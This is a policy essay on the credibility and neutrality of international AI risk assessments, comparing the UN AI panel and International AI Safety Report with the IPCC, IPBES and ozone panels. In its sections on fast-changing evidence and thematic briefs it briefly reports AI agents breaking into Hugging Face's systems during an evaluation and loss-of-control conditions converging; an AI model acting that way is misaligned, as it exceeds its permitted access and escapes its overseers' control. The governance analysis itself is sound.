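# Keeping an international scientific assessment of AI risk credible and politically neutral

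## The assessment panels and what credibility and neutrality mean

A scientific assessment is a structured review in which experts judge how solid the existing research on a problem is and present the results in a form that governments can use to make policy. Governments have commissioned assessments of the ozone layer and the climate since the late 1980s, and of biodiversity since the 2010s. Since 2023 they have started two on artificial intelligence (AI).

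Both AI assessments face the question of whether governments that disagree about AI can accept one account of its risks, and what would make that account believable to them. The UN General Assembly created its AI panel by consensus in August 2025. In late November 2026, one of the Assembly's committees approved a draft resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia had written the draft, which was about support for the panel and the forum it reports to, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. Some of the 57 may have objected mainly to Russia's sponsorship, and voting against the draft did not mean rejecting the panel's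 findings. Still, the consensus that created the panel did not extend to this resolution on supporting it.

### Five bodies

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It replaced a small advisory group from 1986, which Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, describe as underfunded and arguably too distant from policymaking to be effective. Governments oversee the IPCC, as several parties, including US government departments, had wanted. Thousands of volunteer scientists write its reports in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and adaptation to it, and ways of limiting it. Member governments approve the outline before the writing starts and agree on the summary for policymakers line by line at the end.

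The IPCC's success prompted governments to found a similar platform for biodiversity, IPBES, in 2012. In both, governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while experts assess the evidence and write the drafts. This description comes from *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years and IPBES's at three.

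On the ozone panels, expert authors, not governments, settle the wording of the assessments. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-destroying chemicals, convene three panels: one on the science, one on environmental effects, and one on technology and economics. The panels deliver full assessments every four years. Governments get involved afterwards, when the parties meet to decide whether to tighten the treaty's controls.

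The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025. Two short updates came out that autumn. The October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered new capabilities, and the November update, by Bengio and colleagues, covered technical safeguards. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026.

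More than 30 people wrote that edition, and the chair has final responsibility for it. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback. The 29 include China but not the United States. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a Montreal research institute founded by Bengio, run the secretariat.

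The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN AI panel, is the newest of the five. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325. An open call that autumn drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 people, no more than two of any nationality, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, this time by a vote, for a three-year term that runs to February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. In March the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

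The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum to which it presents its work. In a press release the same day, the panel promised a first comprehensive report in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). On 21 September it released its first thematic brief, about AI agents that had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarises the brief. The UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings.

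| Body | Who created it | Who writes | Who signs off | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | World Meteorological Organization and UN Environment Programme, 1988 | Volunteer scientists in three working groups | Member governments | Every six to seven years, with special reports between |
| IPBES | Governments, 2012 | Experts | Member governments | About three years per assessment |
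| Ozone panels | Parties to the Montreal Protocol, late 1980s | Scientists, engineers and economists | The panels' own experts | Every four years; the technology panel also yearly |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | A team of over 30 under the chair | The chair | Roughly yearly, with short updates |
| UN AI panel | UN General Assembly, 2025 | 40 appointed members | The panel itself | Yearly, with thematic briefs |

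Both AI assessments therefore resemble the ozone panels more than the IPCC in how they are signed off. They also share people. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Two further members of the UN AI panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and the UN AI panel cites that report several times. The two teams have partly divided the subject, since the 2026 Safety Report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Where they cover the same ground and agree, their agreement gives a sceptical government weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would.

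### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

In the early 2000s David Cash, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and colleagues compared environmental assessments to find out why some influenced decisions and many did not. They found that scientific quality alone did not explain the difference, and identified three qualities that potential users need to see in an assessment. Credibility means that they believe the assessment is scientifically sound. Legitimacy means that those affected regard the process as fair and open to their views. Relevance, which Cash and colleagues called salience, means that the assessment answers decision-makers' questions in time for them to use it. Because all three depend on the audience's judgement, governments can disagree about whether the same assessment is credible.

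Governments already weigh these qualities differently for AI. When the General Assembly appointed the UN AI panel, the EU stressed scientific excellence and independence, which concern credibility. Iran wanted developing countries to be heard, which concerns legitimacy. China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, which concerns the usefulness of its work. Ukraine supported the panel but raised a potential conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated. Digital Watch reported these statements in *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

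Cash and colleagues also found that strengthening one quality usually weakens another. The IPCC's early history is a clear example. At first its task included debating how to respond to climate change as well as assessing the science. Developing countries objected because Western scientists dominated the field, and a body that mixed science with policy could let Western governments set the terms of any agreement. In 1990 the negotiations moved to a separate committee, and the IPCC confined itself largely to assessment. This made it more acceptable to the countries that had distrusted it, including India, but also less relevant. Pearce and Mahony report the criticism that avoiding questions about values has made the IPCC's reports less useful in practice, especially on adaptation and on cutting emissions.

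The negotiators of the UN AI panel faced a similar choice between legitimacy and credibility. Developing countries argued for a loose link through which governments could give administrative guidance, and for more say in nominations. Governments of the global North opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke, who had been on the developing countries' side of such talks, writes that the Assembly settled for a vague resolution because it could not agree on a more detailed one. The UN AI panel has to write its own rules without guidance from governments, whereas the IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of all member governments to set theirs. This distance from governments should make the panel more credible to scientists, but a government that had no part in setting the rules has less reason to defend unwelcome results.

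### Three meanings of "neutral"

People who ask for a neutral assessment may want one that makes no recommendations, one that favours no government or industry, or one that is open about its value judgements. An assessment can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Making no recommendations is the easiest standard to check, because a reader can look for sentences that tell governments what to do. The IPCC requires its work to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, so authors may describe the evidence and the consequences of each option but may not recommend one. Both AI assessments have adopted the same rule. The UN AI panel sometimes comes close to making a recommendation. Its preliminary report suggests that a global AI fund, which the Secretary-General had proposed, "may help", and calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one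 promising option". Both sentences are hedged enough to stay just within the rule. But the panel lists weaknesses of the existing venues for such talks and none of a UN one, while a plain description of the options would have covered the weaknesses of both.

Whether a panel favours any government or industry depends on who takes part and who pays. Members of the UN AI panel serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, but Oweke counts four of the forty with primary positions at large US technology firms. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* adds that three high-income governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth pay for a body that warns about the concentration of AI power in rich countries and firms. The Safety Report has a similar problem, since a British government institute supplies part of its secretariat and the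 British Crown owns the copyright. None of this is evidence that a funder or an employer changed a finding. Any damage is to legitimacy, which a panel can lose if its arrangements look partial, even when they have no effect on what it writes.

Value judgements can be hidden in methods and definitions that look purely technical. Pearce and Mahony recall the dispute of the mid-1990s over IPCC work that put a lower value on lives in the global South than in the North. Economists commonly infer the value of avoiding a death from what people are able and willing to pay, which rises with income. The method was conventional, but it carried an ethical position that many governments rejected as soon as they saw it. Later, many scenarios in which the world stayed below the agreed threshold of dangerous warming relied on technologies for removing carbon dioxide that barely existed and would have turned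 over huge areas of land to energy crops. Whether societies would accept that use of land was a political question that the scenarios left in the background.

For AI, the argument has begun with the definition of AI itself. In 2019 the OECD described an AI system as working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped those words in 2023. The UN AI panel now writes of systems that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of objectives or of anyone who sets them. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this wording looks neutral but steers policy away from the companies that build the systems. His title goes too far, since he quotes a line from the panel's report that blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions, and the panel also points out that private firms decide on safeguards and release. But his narrower point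 about the wording holds, because several accurate definitions were available, each drew attention to something different, and no experiment could have shown which was right.

The same is true of many choices that authors cannot avoid, so no assessment can be wholly free of value judgements. Authors must decide which harms to cover and how much evidence is enough to state a conclusion. Philosophers of science call the second problem inductive risk. Suppose a panel is deciding whether to state that AI agents can evade current monitoring. Let *F* be the harm from saying so if it is false, for instance through needless regulation, and *M* the harm from staying silent if it is true. The panel minimises expected harm by making the statement when its probability exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If silence would be, say, twenty times worse, the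 threshold is 1/21, or just under 5%. Research can change the probability but cannot settle how much worse one mistake is than the other, since that depends on which losses matter and to whom.

Authors can reduce this problem a good deal by reporting the probability and leaving the threshold to governments, which is one reason to use fixed terms for probability. But they must still choose which outcomes deserve an estimate, and in reaching any estimate they make smaller decisions about which studies to trust and when to stop looking. An achievable standard is for a panel to disclose its main value choices and show whether different choices would change its conclusions.

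### How AI differs from climate and ozone

The climate changes over decades, so an IPCC report remains usable for most of the six or seven years until the next. AI changes too quickly for that. The UN AI panel's preliminary report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If the slower rate held, that length would more than triple between two annual reports and grow more than a thousandfold over a six-year cycle.

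Conclusions go out of date as fast as numbers do. In February 2026 the Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, said that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. In September the UN AI panel issued its brief on the Hugging Face breach, and Bengio, as co-chair, said that the three conditions that could lead to loss of control had come together in a real system. The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, because they define loss of control differently. The Safety Report reserves the term for systems that nobody controls and that nobody has a clear way to bring back under control, while the panel applies it when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Still, a minister who had read only the February text would have been poorly informed by the autumn. Publishing quickly also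 has a drawback. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and the panel released this one as an advance unedited version.

Companies also hold much of the evidence. In 2025 the private sector produced 91% of notable AI models, and the UN AI panel reports that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Climate scientists work largely with measurements and models from public agencies and universities, which other scientists can check. The ozone panels are a closer precedent, because their technology panel needed industry engineers to judge which substitute chemicals would work. But independent scientists could always measure the chemicals in the atmosphere, whatever the manufacturers disclosed, while outsiders have no comparable way to measure an unreleased AI model.

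Experts disagree more about the largest risks of AI than climate scientists now do about the causes of warming, partly because of the state of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but based on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities. The UN AI panel claims only a "broad consensus" and expects no member to endorse every point. Outside the panels the gap is wider. Bengio said at the July launch that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow, whereas Salvaggio regards warnings of human extinction as free advertising for the industry. Climate science, too, was less settled when its assessments began. In 1990 the IPCC expected observations to take a decade or more to confirm the enhanced greenhouse effect beyond doubt.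 The IPCC's first report is therefore a better guide to what an AI assessment can achieve today than its sixth, completed in 2023.

The UN AI panel's findings also don't feed into any treaty. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can respond to an ozone assessment by changing the controls on a chemical, and the IPCC's reports inform negotiations under the UN climate convention. The UN AI panel presents its work to the Global Dialogue, which has no power to regulate or enforce anything. An assessment can come before a treaty, and the IPCC's first report came out two years before the climate convention. But when no binding decision is expected, governments probably have less reason to fight over the wording of an AI panel's reports, and less reason to read them. The ozone panels' experience is hardest to apply to AI here, because their experts were writing for governments that had already agreed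 to act.

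## Writing the mandate

A mandate is the founding text in which governments decide who controls an assessment, what it covers and what its authors must deliver. The UN AI panel's mandate, resolution 79/325, is only four pages long, partly because governments settled several disputes by leaving things out. They took eleven months to agree on it after promising such a panel in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024.

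### Who controls the assessment

The "panel" in the IPCC's name is its 195 member governments. They meet twice a year, decide which reports to produce, elect the experts who lead the work, approve the outlines and agree on the summaries. In *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) recommend similarly close government involvement in a new panel on drug-resistant infections. They argue that those who must act on findings should help produce them. A government that helped choose the questions and agreed to the summary will find it harder to disown the results in later negotiations, and its officials learn about the subject along the way. They acknowledge that this involvement also brings politics into the assessment.

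Their evidence comes from more than 40 interviews, observation of IPCC sessions, and discussions with people who had worked in the IPCC or studied it. These people can describe how taking part builds commitment, but they cannot compare the IPCC with a climate panel that excludes governments. The Montreal Protocol's ozone panels offer a rough comparison. Experts on those panels sign off on their own findings, and the treaty's parties have repeatedly tightened its controls after receiving them. So governments can act on an assessment without signing off on it, at least when a treaty obliges them to consider it.

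The argument for leaving the findings to independent experts is that nobody with a stake in them can block or weaken them. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace a related idea to the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, which the General Assembly created in 1955. Member states nominate its scientists, but the committee only evaluates sources of radiation and their effects, and leaves safety standards to bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Velasco and colleagues credit this separation with keeping the committee trusted through nearly seven decades of geopolitical tension. Radiation is a favourable case, though, because scientists can measure doses and the committee doesn't address economic costs, benefits or policy options. The UN AI panel has to cover opportunities as well as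 risks, so it can't limit its scope in the same way.

The International AI Safety Report follows a third model, in which governments commission a chair. According to Bengio and colleagues, the governments at the Bletchley summit asked for the report, and the experts then had full discretion over its content. Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, the secretariat advises on who should write the report and the chair decides. This model makes one person clearly responsible, and it is fast. The interim version came out six months after the summit. The UN AI panel's preliminary report came out 21 months after the Compact, and the panel's 40 members had less than five of those months to write it. But a government that distrusts the chair has a ready reason to dismiss the report, and governments that were not at Bletchley had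 no part in commissioning it.

Oweke made the main argument against too much distance from governments in June 2026. He accepts that excessive government involvement can damage credibility, but warns that complete isolation can make the findings irrelevant to the people who write policy. Older assessments found an audience because governments treated the report as their own, as at the IPCC, or because a treaty obliged them to consider it, as with ozone. The UN AI panel has neither advantage, so the warning applies most strongly to it. The Safety Report has no treaty behind it either, but the governments that nominated its advisers at least have someone who has read the drafts.

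### Who chooses the questions

Governments can help choose the questions an assessment covers without having a say in its answers, and the older panels have formal procedures for this. The IPCC calls its procedure scoping. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, who meet to draft an outline with chapter titles and a list of topics under each. Governments then debate the outline in plenary, change it if they wish, and approve it before anyone recruits authors. For the three main reports of the current cycle, experts drafted the outlines in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024, and governments approved them in Hangzhou by 1 March 2025. At the same session, governments failed to agree on the outline of a separate report on how countries should account for carbon dioxide removal, and postponed it.

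The procedure also lets governments request reports on new topics. In December 2015 the parties to the climate convention invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, a limit that small island states had fought for. The IPCC accepted, and published the report in October 2018. Because governments had asked for the report, it had an audience before it was written. But a process that takes almost three years would be far too slow for AI.

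Approving an outline also gives governments influence that is hard for outsiders to notice. If a government removes a topic from the outline, the authors never assemble evidence on it, so there is nothing to leak. Deleting a sentence from a finished summary is more visible because the authors are in the room and journalists can find out. If governments had to approve an outline for AI, a country with leading developers could object to a chapter on loss of control, and one that uses AI to watch its citizens could object to a chapter on surveillance.

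IPBES makes requests more visible. Its secretariat invites them from governments and from the bodies that run biodiversity treaties, and takes suggestions from other organisations. Anyone submitting a request must explain how urgent it is, which decisions it would serve and whether enough literature exists. IPBES's 25-member expert panel and its bureau rank the requests, and the plenary decides which to take up. Outsiders can then compare what governments asked for with what they got.

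The two AI assessments have nothing comparable. The chair and writers of the Safety Report decide its scope, so the 2026 edition could drop bias and privacy without a vote. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also chooses its own topics, although it wrote in July 2026 that it would take the outcomes of the Global Dialogue into account and "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". That offer goes beyond the resolution, which gave governments no right to set tasks.

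The panel's choice of subjects for its thematic briefs would be safer with a published procedure. In July the panel gave an incomplete list of possible subjects, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. It then published briefs in September and November on two subjects that were not on the list. The September brief was about the Hugging Face breach, and the reason for that choice is clear. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the November brief, which covers what countries need in order to benefit from AI. China had urged the panel to treat that subject as a core issue, and the Assembly had stressed it in the resolution. The panel may have judged it important, as many developing countries do. But without a public record of requests, outsiders cannot tell whether a government prompted the choice.

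### Why the ozone panels are separate

The Montreal Protocol has the most demanding assessment clause of the cases here. Article 6 requires the treaty's member governments to assess its controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts and set the panels' terms of reference. The experts then have a year to report. Governments therefore choose the questions and must consider the answers, but only the experts write the answers.

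The parties also divided the experts into four panels, then soon merged the technology and economics panels, which left the three that exist today. The industry engineers who judge substitutes and their costs therefore sit on a different panel from the scientists who assess the ozone layer.

The division protected the science from quarrels about money. In 2003 the parties could not agree how much methyl bromide, a fumigant, farmers could keep using after the phase-out date. They argued over the advice of a committee under the technology panel, and needed an extraordinary meeting in March 2004 to settle the matter. Farmers and manufacturers had a lot at stake in that advice, but they had no comparable opening to attack the finding that bromine destroys ozone, because it came from different people in a separate report. The IPCC's separation is weaker because, although its three working groups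 have different authors, the same plenary approves all their summaries.

The UN AI panel has no such separation. The same 40 members sign one report on AI's capabilities, economic effects, risks and governance. A government that dislikes the panel's positive comments about a UN-based platform for talks can use them to cast doubt on its findings about loss of control. The resolution allows working groups, so the panel could publish separate reports on risks and on policy options without asking the Assembly. Separating the two would be harder than it was for ozone, because the danger from an AI system depends partly on whether its safeguards work, whereas the damage a bromine atom does in the stratosphere is the same whatever a substitute costs. The report on risks would therefore have to include evidence on safeguards, but evidence on laws, institutions and costs could go in the report on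 policy options.

### Resolution 79/325 and its drafts

The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* records that Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and issued six texts between February and July 2025. The texts show what changed but not which government asked for each change. Evidence of who wanted what comes from outside groups' submissions and from Oweke's account.

| Text (2025) | Research task | Output | Link to governments |
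|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Assessments, horizon scanning, early warnings and targeted research | At least one assessment a year, plus briefs | The Global Dialogue may suggest topics |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Assessments, including "undertaking analysis" | Timely outputs, including one annual report | The Dialogue's co-chairs pass on suggestions |
| First revision, 15 May | Existing research only | One annual policy-relevant report, plus briefs | A new plenary of governments gives input twice a year |
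| Second revision, 4 June | Existing research only | The same, now "non-prescriptive" | One exchange of views a year with the Assembly |
| Third revision, 24 June | Existing research only | Unchanged | Up to two exchanges a year |
| Resolution, 26 August | Existing research only | Unchanged | Up to two exchanges a year, with the co-chairs |

The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), tasks the panel with issuing assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The UN's earlier *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) would also have had the panel do horizon scanning, give early warnings about fast-moving technologies and initiate research on gaps in countries' capacity. CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, asked that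 panel members draw on existing research "rather than initiating new research projects", arguing that this would be cheaper and more efficient. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked for a clear statement that the panel would do no new research, and proposed deleting a reference to identifying "model biases". The next drafts included the limit and dropped the reference. This does not prove that business lobbying caused the changes, because the IPCC works under the same limit and governments worried about cost had their own reasons to want it.

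The limit matters more for AI than for climate because companies hold so much of the evidence. If developers publish nothing about a risk, the panel has little to synthesise, and it has no mandate to run its own tests. In practice, the panel has interpreted the clause broadly. The September brief on the Hugging Face breach came out within weeks of the summer it describes, before researchers could have published much about the incident. The brief related the incident to wider research, but it also served as the kind of early warning that the drafters had removed from the mandate. Waiting for the literature would have made it useless. Still, a government that disliked such a brief could argue, with some support in the text, that the panel had exceeded its mandate.

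**One annual report, with briefs.** The elements paper set a minimum of one assessment a year. The final resolution specifies "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report including thematic briefs". Read strictly, "including" makes the briefs part of the annual report, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the resolution "explicitly provides for" briefs in addition to the report. The drafting history supports the panel's reading. The first revision provided for briefs alongside the annual report, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil-society project that followed the talks. The ambiguity would matter if someone claimed that the ban on prescription covers only the annual report. The drafters added "non-prescriptive" in the second revision, and CADE's *Second revision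 of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) treats the addition as a clarification.

**Updates to the Assembly.** The drafts changed most on this point. In May the negotiators proposed a "Plenary on AI", a new body under the General Assembly that would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input, and would have had a role in choosing members. This comes close to the link that, by Oweke's account, developing countries wanted and the global North opposed. By 4 June it had been dropped. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the digital rights group Global Partners Digital, credits the May draft with important improvements but raises serious concerns about whether the panel and the Dialogue would be transparent and effective. The Assembly finally asked the panel for updates "up to twice a year to hear views". The co-chairs must listen, but they need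 not reply or change anything, and "up to" sets no minimum. This protects the authors, but it leaves a government with a serious objection no formal way to get an answer.

The Assembly set no rules for how the panel makes decisions, who reviews drafts, how members record dissent or how the panel corrects mistakes. It also did not mention the Safety Report, although the Chamber of Commerce had warned of duplication and conflicting conclusions between scientific bodies. Oweke points out that the panel has no plenary to settle these matters, so the task falls to its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. The Safety Report is much less formal, but the UK government's document for it sets out who does what and has a section on managing disputes.

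One effect of the silence is that the panel and its critics both describe the mandate as including a duty that the resolution does not contain. The panel describes its mandate as being "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements". Tech Policy Press then faulted the preliminary report for presenting a smoothed consensus when, it said, the mandate was explicitly to document both. The resolution mentions scientific credibility and rigour, and documenting disagreement is a reasonable way to honour them, but the panel set that standard itself and could drop it without breaching the resolution.

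### The military exclusion

The Assembly excluded military AI in the preamble, ahead of the numbered paragraphs. The exclusion grew from draft to draft. In the second revision, UN negotiators used "non-military" only to describe the Global Digital Compact. In the third, UN (2025), they applied it to the resolution itself, and in the fourth they extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The Assembly kept that wording, which limits what the Panel's 40 scientists may assess.

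Governments probably would not have agreed on a mandate without some kind of military exclusion, because they guard military information closely and negotiate over autonomous weapons elsewhere. The exclusion is easy to apply to those weapons, and the preliminary report leaves them out. It is harder to apply to technologies that have both military and civilian uses. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025) found that people can misuse civilian AI for cyberattacks, influence operations and weapons development, and that the open release of powerful models could affect how countries compete in military technology. A panel that covers only civilian AI therefore cannot avoid these subjects.

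The preliminary report shows the problem. The panel treats malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain", but on the same page it lists such misuse by non-state actors as a gap in the evidence. It says that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy dangerous biological agents, and that the extent of the risk is still poorly understood.

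That line depends on who the user is, but the evidence is mostly the same for any user. Suppose researchers test whether a model helps people without laboratory training to plan work on a pathogen. The result applies to both a terrorist group and a government programme with inexperienced staff, but the panel may discuss only the terrorist group. The line also fails when the user is unknown or when a government acts through a private group. The panel does not apply this line to cyberattacks. Its report describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found old flaws in widely used software, and does not exclude the use of such flaws by armed forces.

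The exclusion does limited damage for chemical weapons, because the organisation that oversees the ban on them has its own scientific advisory board. The treaty banning biological weapons had no equivalent when the Assembly adopted the resolution. The exclusion therefore does the most damage for state biological programmes, where no other permanent body was ready to take on the work. Bengio and colleagues cover biological and chemical weapons in the Safety Report, which fills part of the gap for governments that trust it.

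The panel could narrow the problem without a new resolution. It could assess what a model enables any user to do, but not military doctrine, deployments or named state programmes. A government might still object, but the panel could state this rule in advance and apply it to both biology and cybersecurity.

### What to settle before the work starts

The IPCC's first mandate shows the risk of asking for too much. In 1988 the General Assembly asked the new panel what a future climate convention might contain, which made the panel an early round of the negotiations until they moved elsewhere in 1990. The radiation committee shows the risk of asking for too little. Velasco and colleagues note that its clear mandate keeps it away from economic effects and policy options, and that the committee can be slow to respond to new issues. AI changes so fast that a detailed list of topics would soon be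 out of date, so a mandate should set firm procedures but leave the choice of topics flexible.

Governments should decide who may propose a question, who may reject it, and whether requests are public. They should name someone to rule on borderline cases under any exclusion and require reasons for each ruling. They should also state whether fast briefs must meet the same standard as the main report, and set a deadline for the panel to publish its rules of procedure, ideally before it drafts any findings. The UN AI panel could adopt most of these rules itself. Rules that governments had agreed beforehand would be harder to attack as self-serving, but if the panel publishes its own before its next annual report, due in May 2027, they would still be in place before the findings that governments are most likely to dispute.

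The flaws in a bad mandate usually show in the reports before anyone amends it. Reports describe duties that the founding text does not contain, as the panel's did with disagreement. They treat the same hazard as within scope in one passage and outside it in another. Governments that dislike a finding dispute whether the panel was allowed to reach it, without having to address the evidence. The Assembly can revisit the panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027, and such disputes would be a better guide to what needs changing than another general debate about independence.

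## Choosing the experts and managing their conflicts of interest

The people who know most about a technology often earn their living from it. An assessment panel loses knowledge if it excludes them, but including them gives critics an easy objection. Panels deal with this in six steps. Governments or other bodies nominate candidates, and someone selects among them. The experts disclose their interests, and a committee or officer judges whether any of them is a conflict. An expert with a conflict then gives up the interest or stays out of the work it affects (recusal). Last, the panel decides how much of this to publish. The UN AI panel's founding resolution covers nomination, selection and disclosure, but not what happens after an expert discloses an interest.

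### Nomination and selection

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors for the IPCC, and the elected scientists who lead each working group choose among them. In August 2025 they chose 664 people from 3,771 nominations for the main reports of the current cycle. Governments and other organisations similarly propose experts for IPBES, and its standing expert panel makes the selection, according to IISD, a Canadian institute that reports on UN environmental talks.

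Governments have more control over who serves on the ozone technology panel. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, only the parties to the treaty may nominate its 18 to 22 members, whom they jointly appoint for up to four years at a time. About half should come from developing countries, and nobody who currently represents a government may serve. The panel also publishes a list of the expertise it has and the expertise it still needs, so that governments know whom to nominate. An AI panel could easily publish a similar list, which would show early on if, say, no member had ever run safety tests on a large model.

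Bengio chooses the International AI Safety Report's writers without nominations. Companies take part mainly as reviewers. The January 2025 edition listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu among the organisations that had commented. Reviewing lets company experts correct technical errors without having a vote on the conclusions, but written comments are less useful than having an engineer present to explain why a test failed.

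The UN AI panel had the most open nominations. Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* lists fields from machine learning and robotics to health, climate, ethics and governance. Under the UN resolution, the Secretary-General had to weigh expertise, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments had nominated. The resolution also barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or the same affiliation. The Secretary-General recommended about one applicant in 65.

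The open call widened the pool of candidates but left the choice to the Secretary-General's office. António Guterres announced 40 names for the 40 seats on 4 February 2026, and the members' term began on 12 February, according to IISD. Governments had about a week to review the names and no runners-up to compare them with.

The Assembly then approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, as Digital Watch reported. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States objected to the panel itself, calling it an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Russian nominee whose potential conflict of interest worried Ukraine was presumably Andrei Neznamov, the only Russian among the 40. He is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops its own AI models, and he chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, according to the United Nations'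 *Panel Members*. The Assembly appointed him with the others. The resolution gave it no procedure for examining individual candidates, so Ukraine could do little except record its concern and abstain.

The limit of two members per nationality also does less to spread membership across countries than it seems to. Only two members are listed under the United States, but at least seven work at American universities or companies. The member listed under Iran teaches at Carnegie Mellon, and the members from Senegal and Latvia both teach at Princeton. These people may know their home countries well, and a panel that excluded emigrants would lose many of the best researchers from poorer countries. Still, a government that wanted to hear from people who work with the same shortages of computing power and data as its own researchers got fewer of them than the list of nationalities suggests. Publishing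 members' countries of work next to their nationalities would show this.

### The allegations against the IPCC's chair

The IPCC worked for more than twenty years without a conflict-of-interest policy. In December 2009 *The Sunday Telegraph* suggested that its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, had made a fortune from links with companies that stood to gain from climate policy. Pachauri ran a research institute in New Delhi and advised several banks and investment firms, including Deutsche Bank. He said the fees went to the institute. The accounting firm KPMG examined his finances at the institute's request and in March 2010 reported no evidence that he had profited personally. The newspaper apologised in August 2010. That month an outside review recommended a conflict policy, and the IPCC adopted one in May 2011. In November it adopted procedures for applying the policy, which took effect immediately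 for everyone covered. Pachauri remained chair until 2015, when he resigned over an unrelated matter.

The accusation against the then chair of the IPCC took eight months to clear up. A public list of his advisory posts, showing where the fees went, might have answered it in a day. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy would only partly fix this, because the IPCC keeps its disclosure forms confidential. If a chair faced the same accusation today, the public could learn that a committee had looked at the form, but not what the chair had written on it.

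### Conflict of interest and bias

The IPCC (2024) distinguishes a conflict of interest from bias in its current policy. Experts have a conflict if a current interest could significantly impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage, and in particular if they stand to gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. They are biased if they hold a strong view on the subject, whether or not they gain from it. A panel has to remove or contain a conflict, but it can balance a bias by choosing other authors with different views, since excluding everyone with a strong view would probably leave it without experts.

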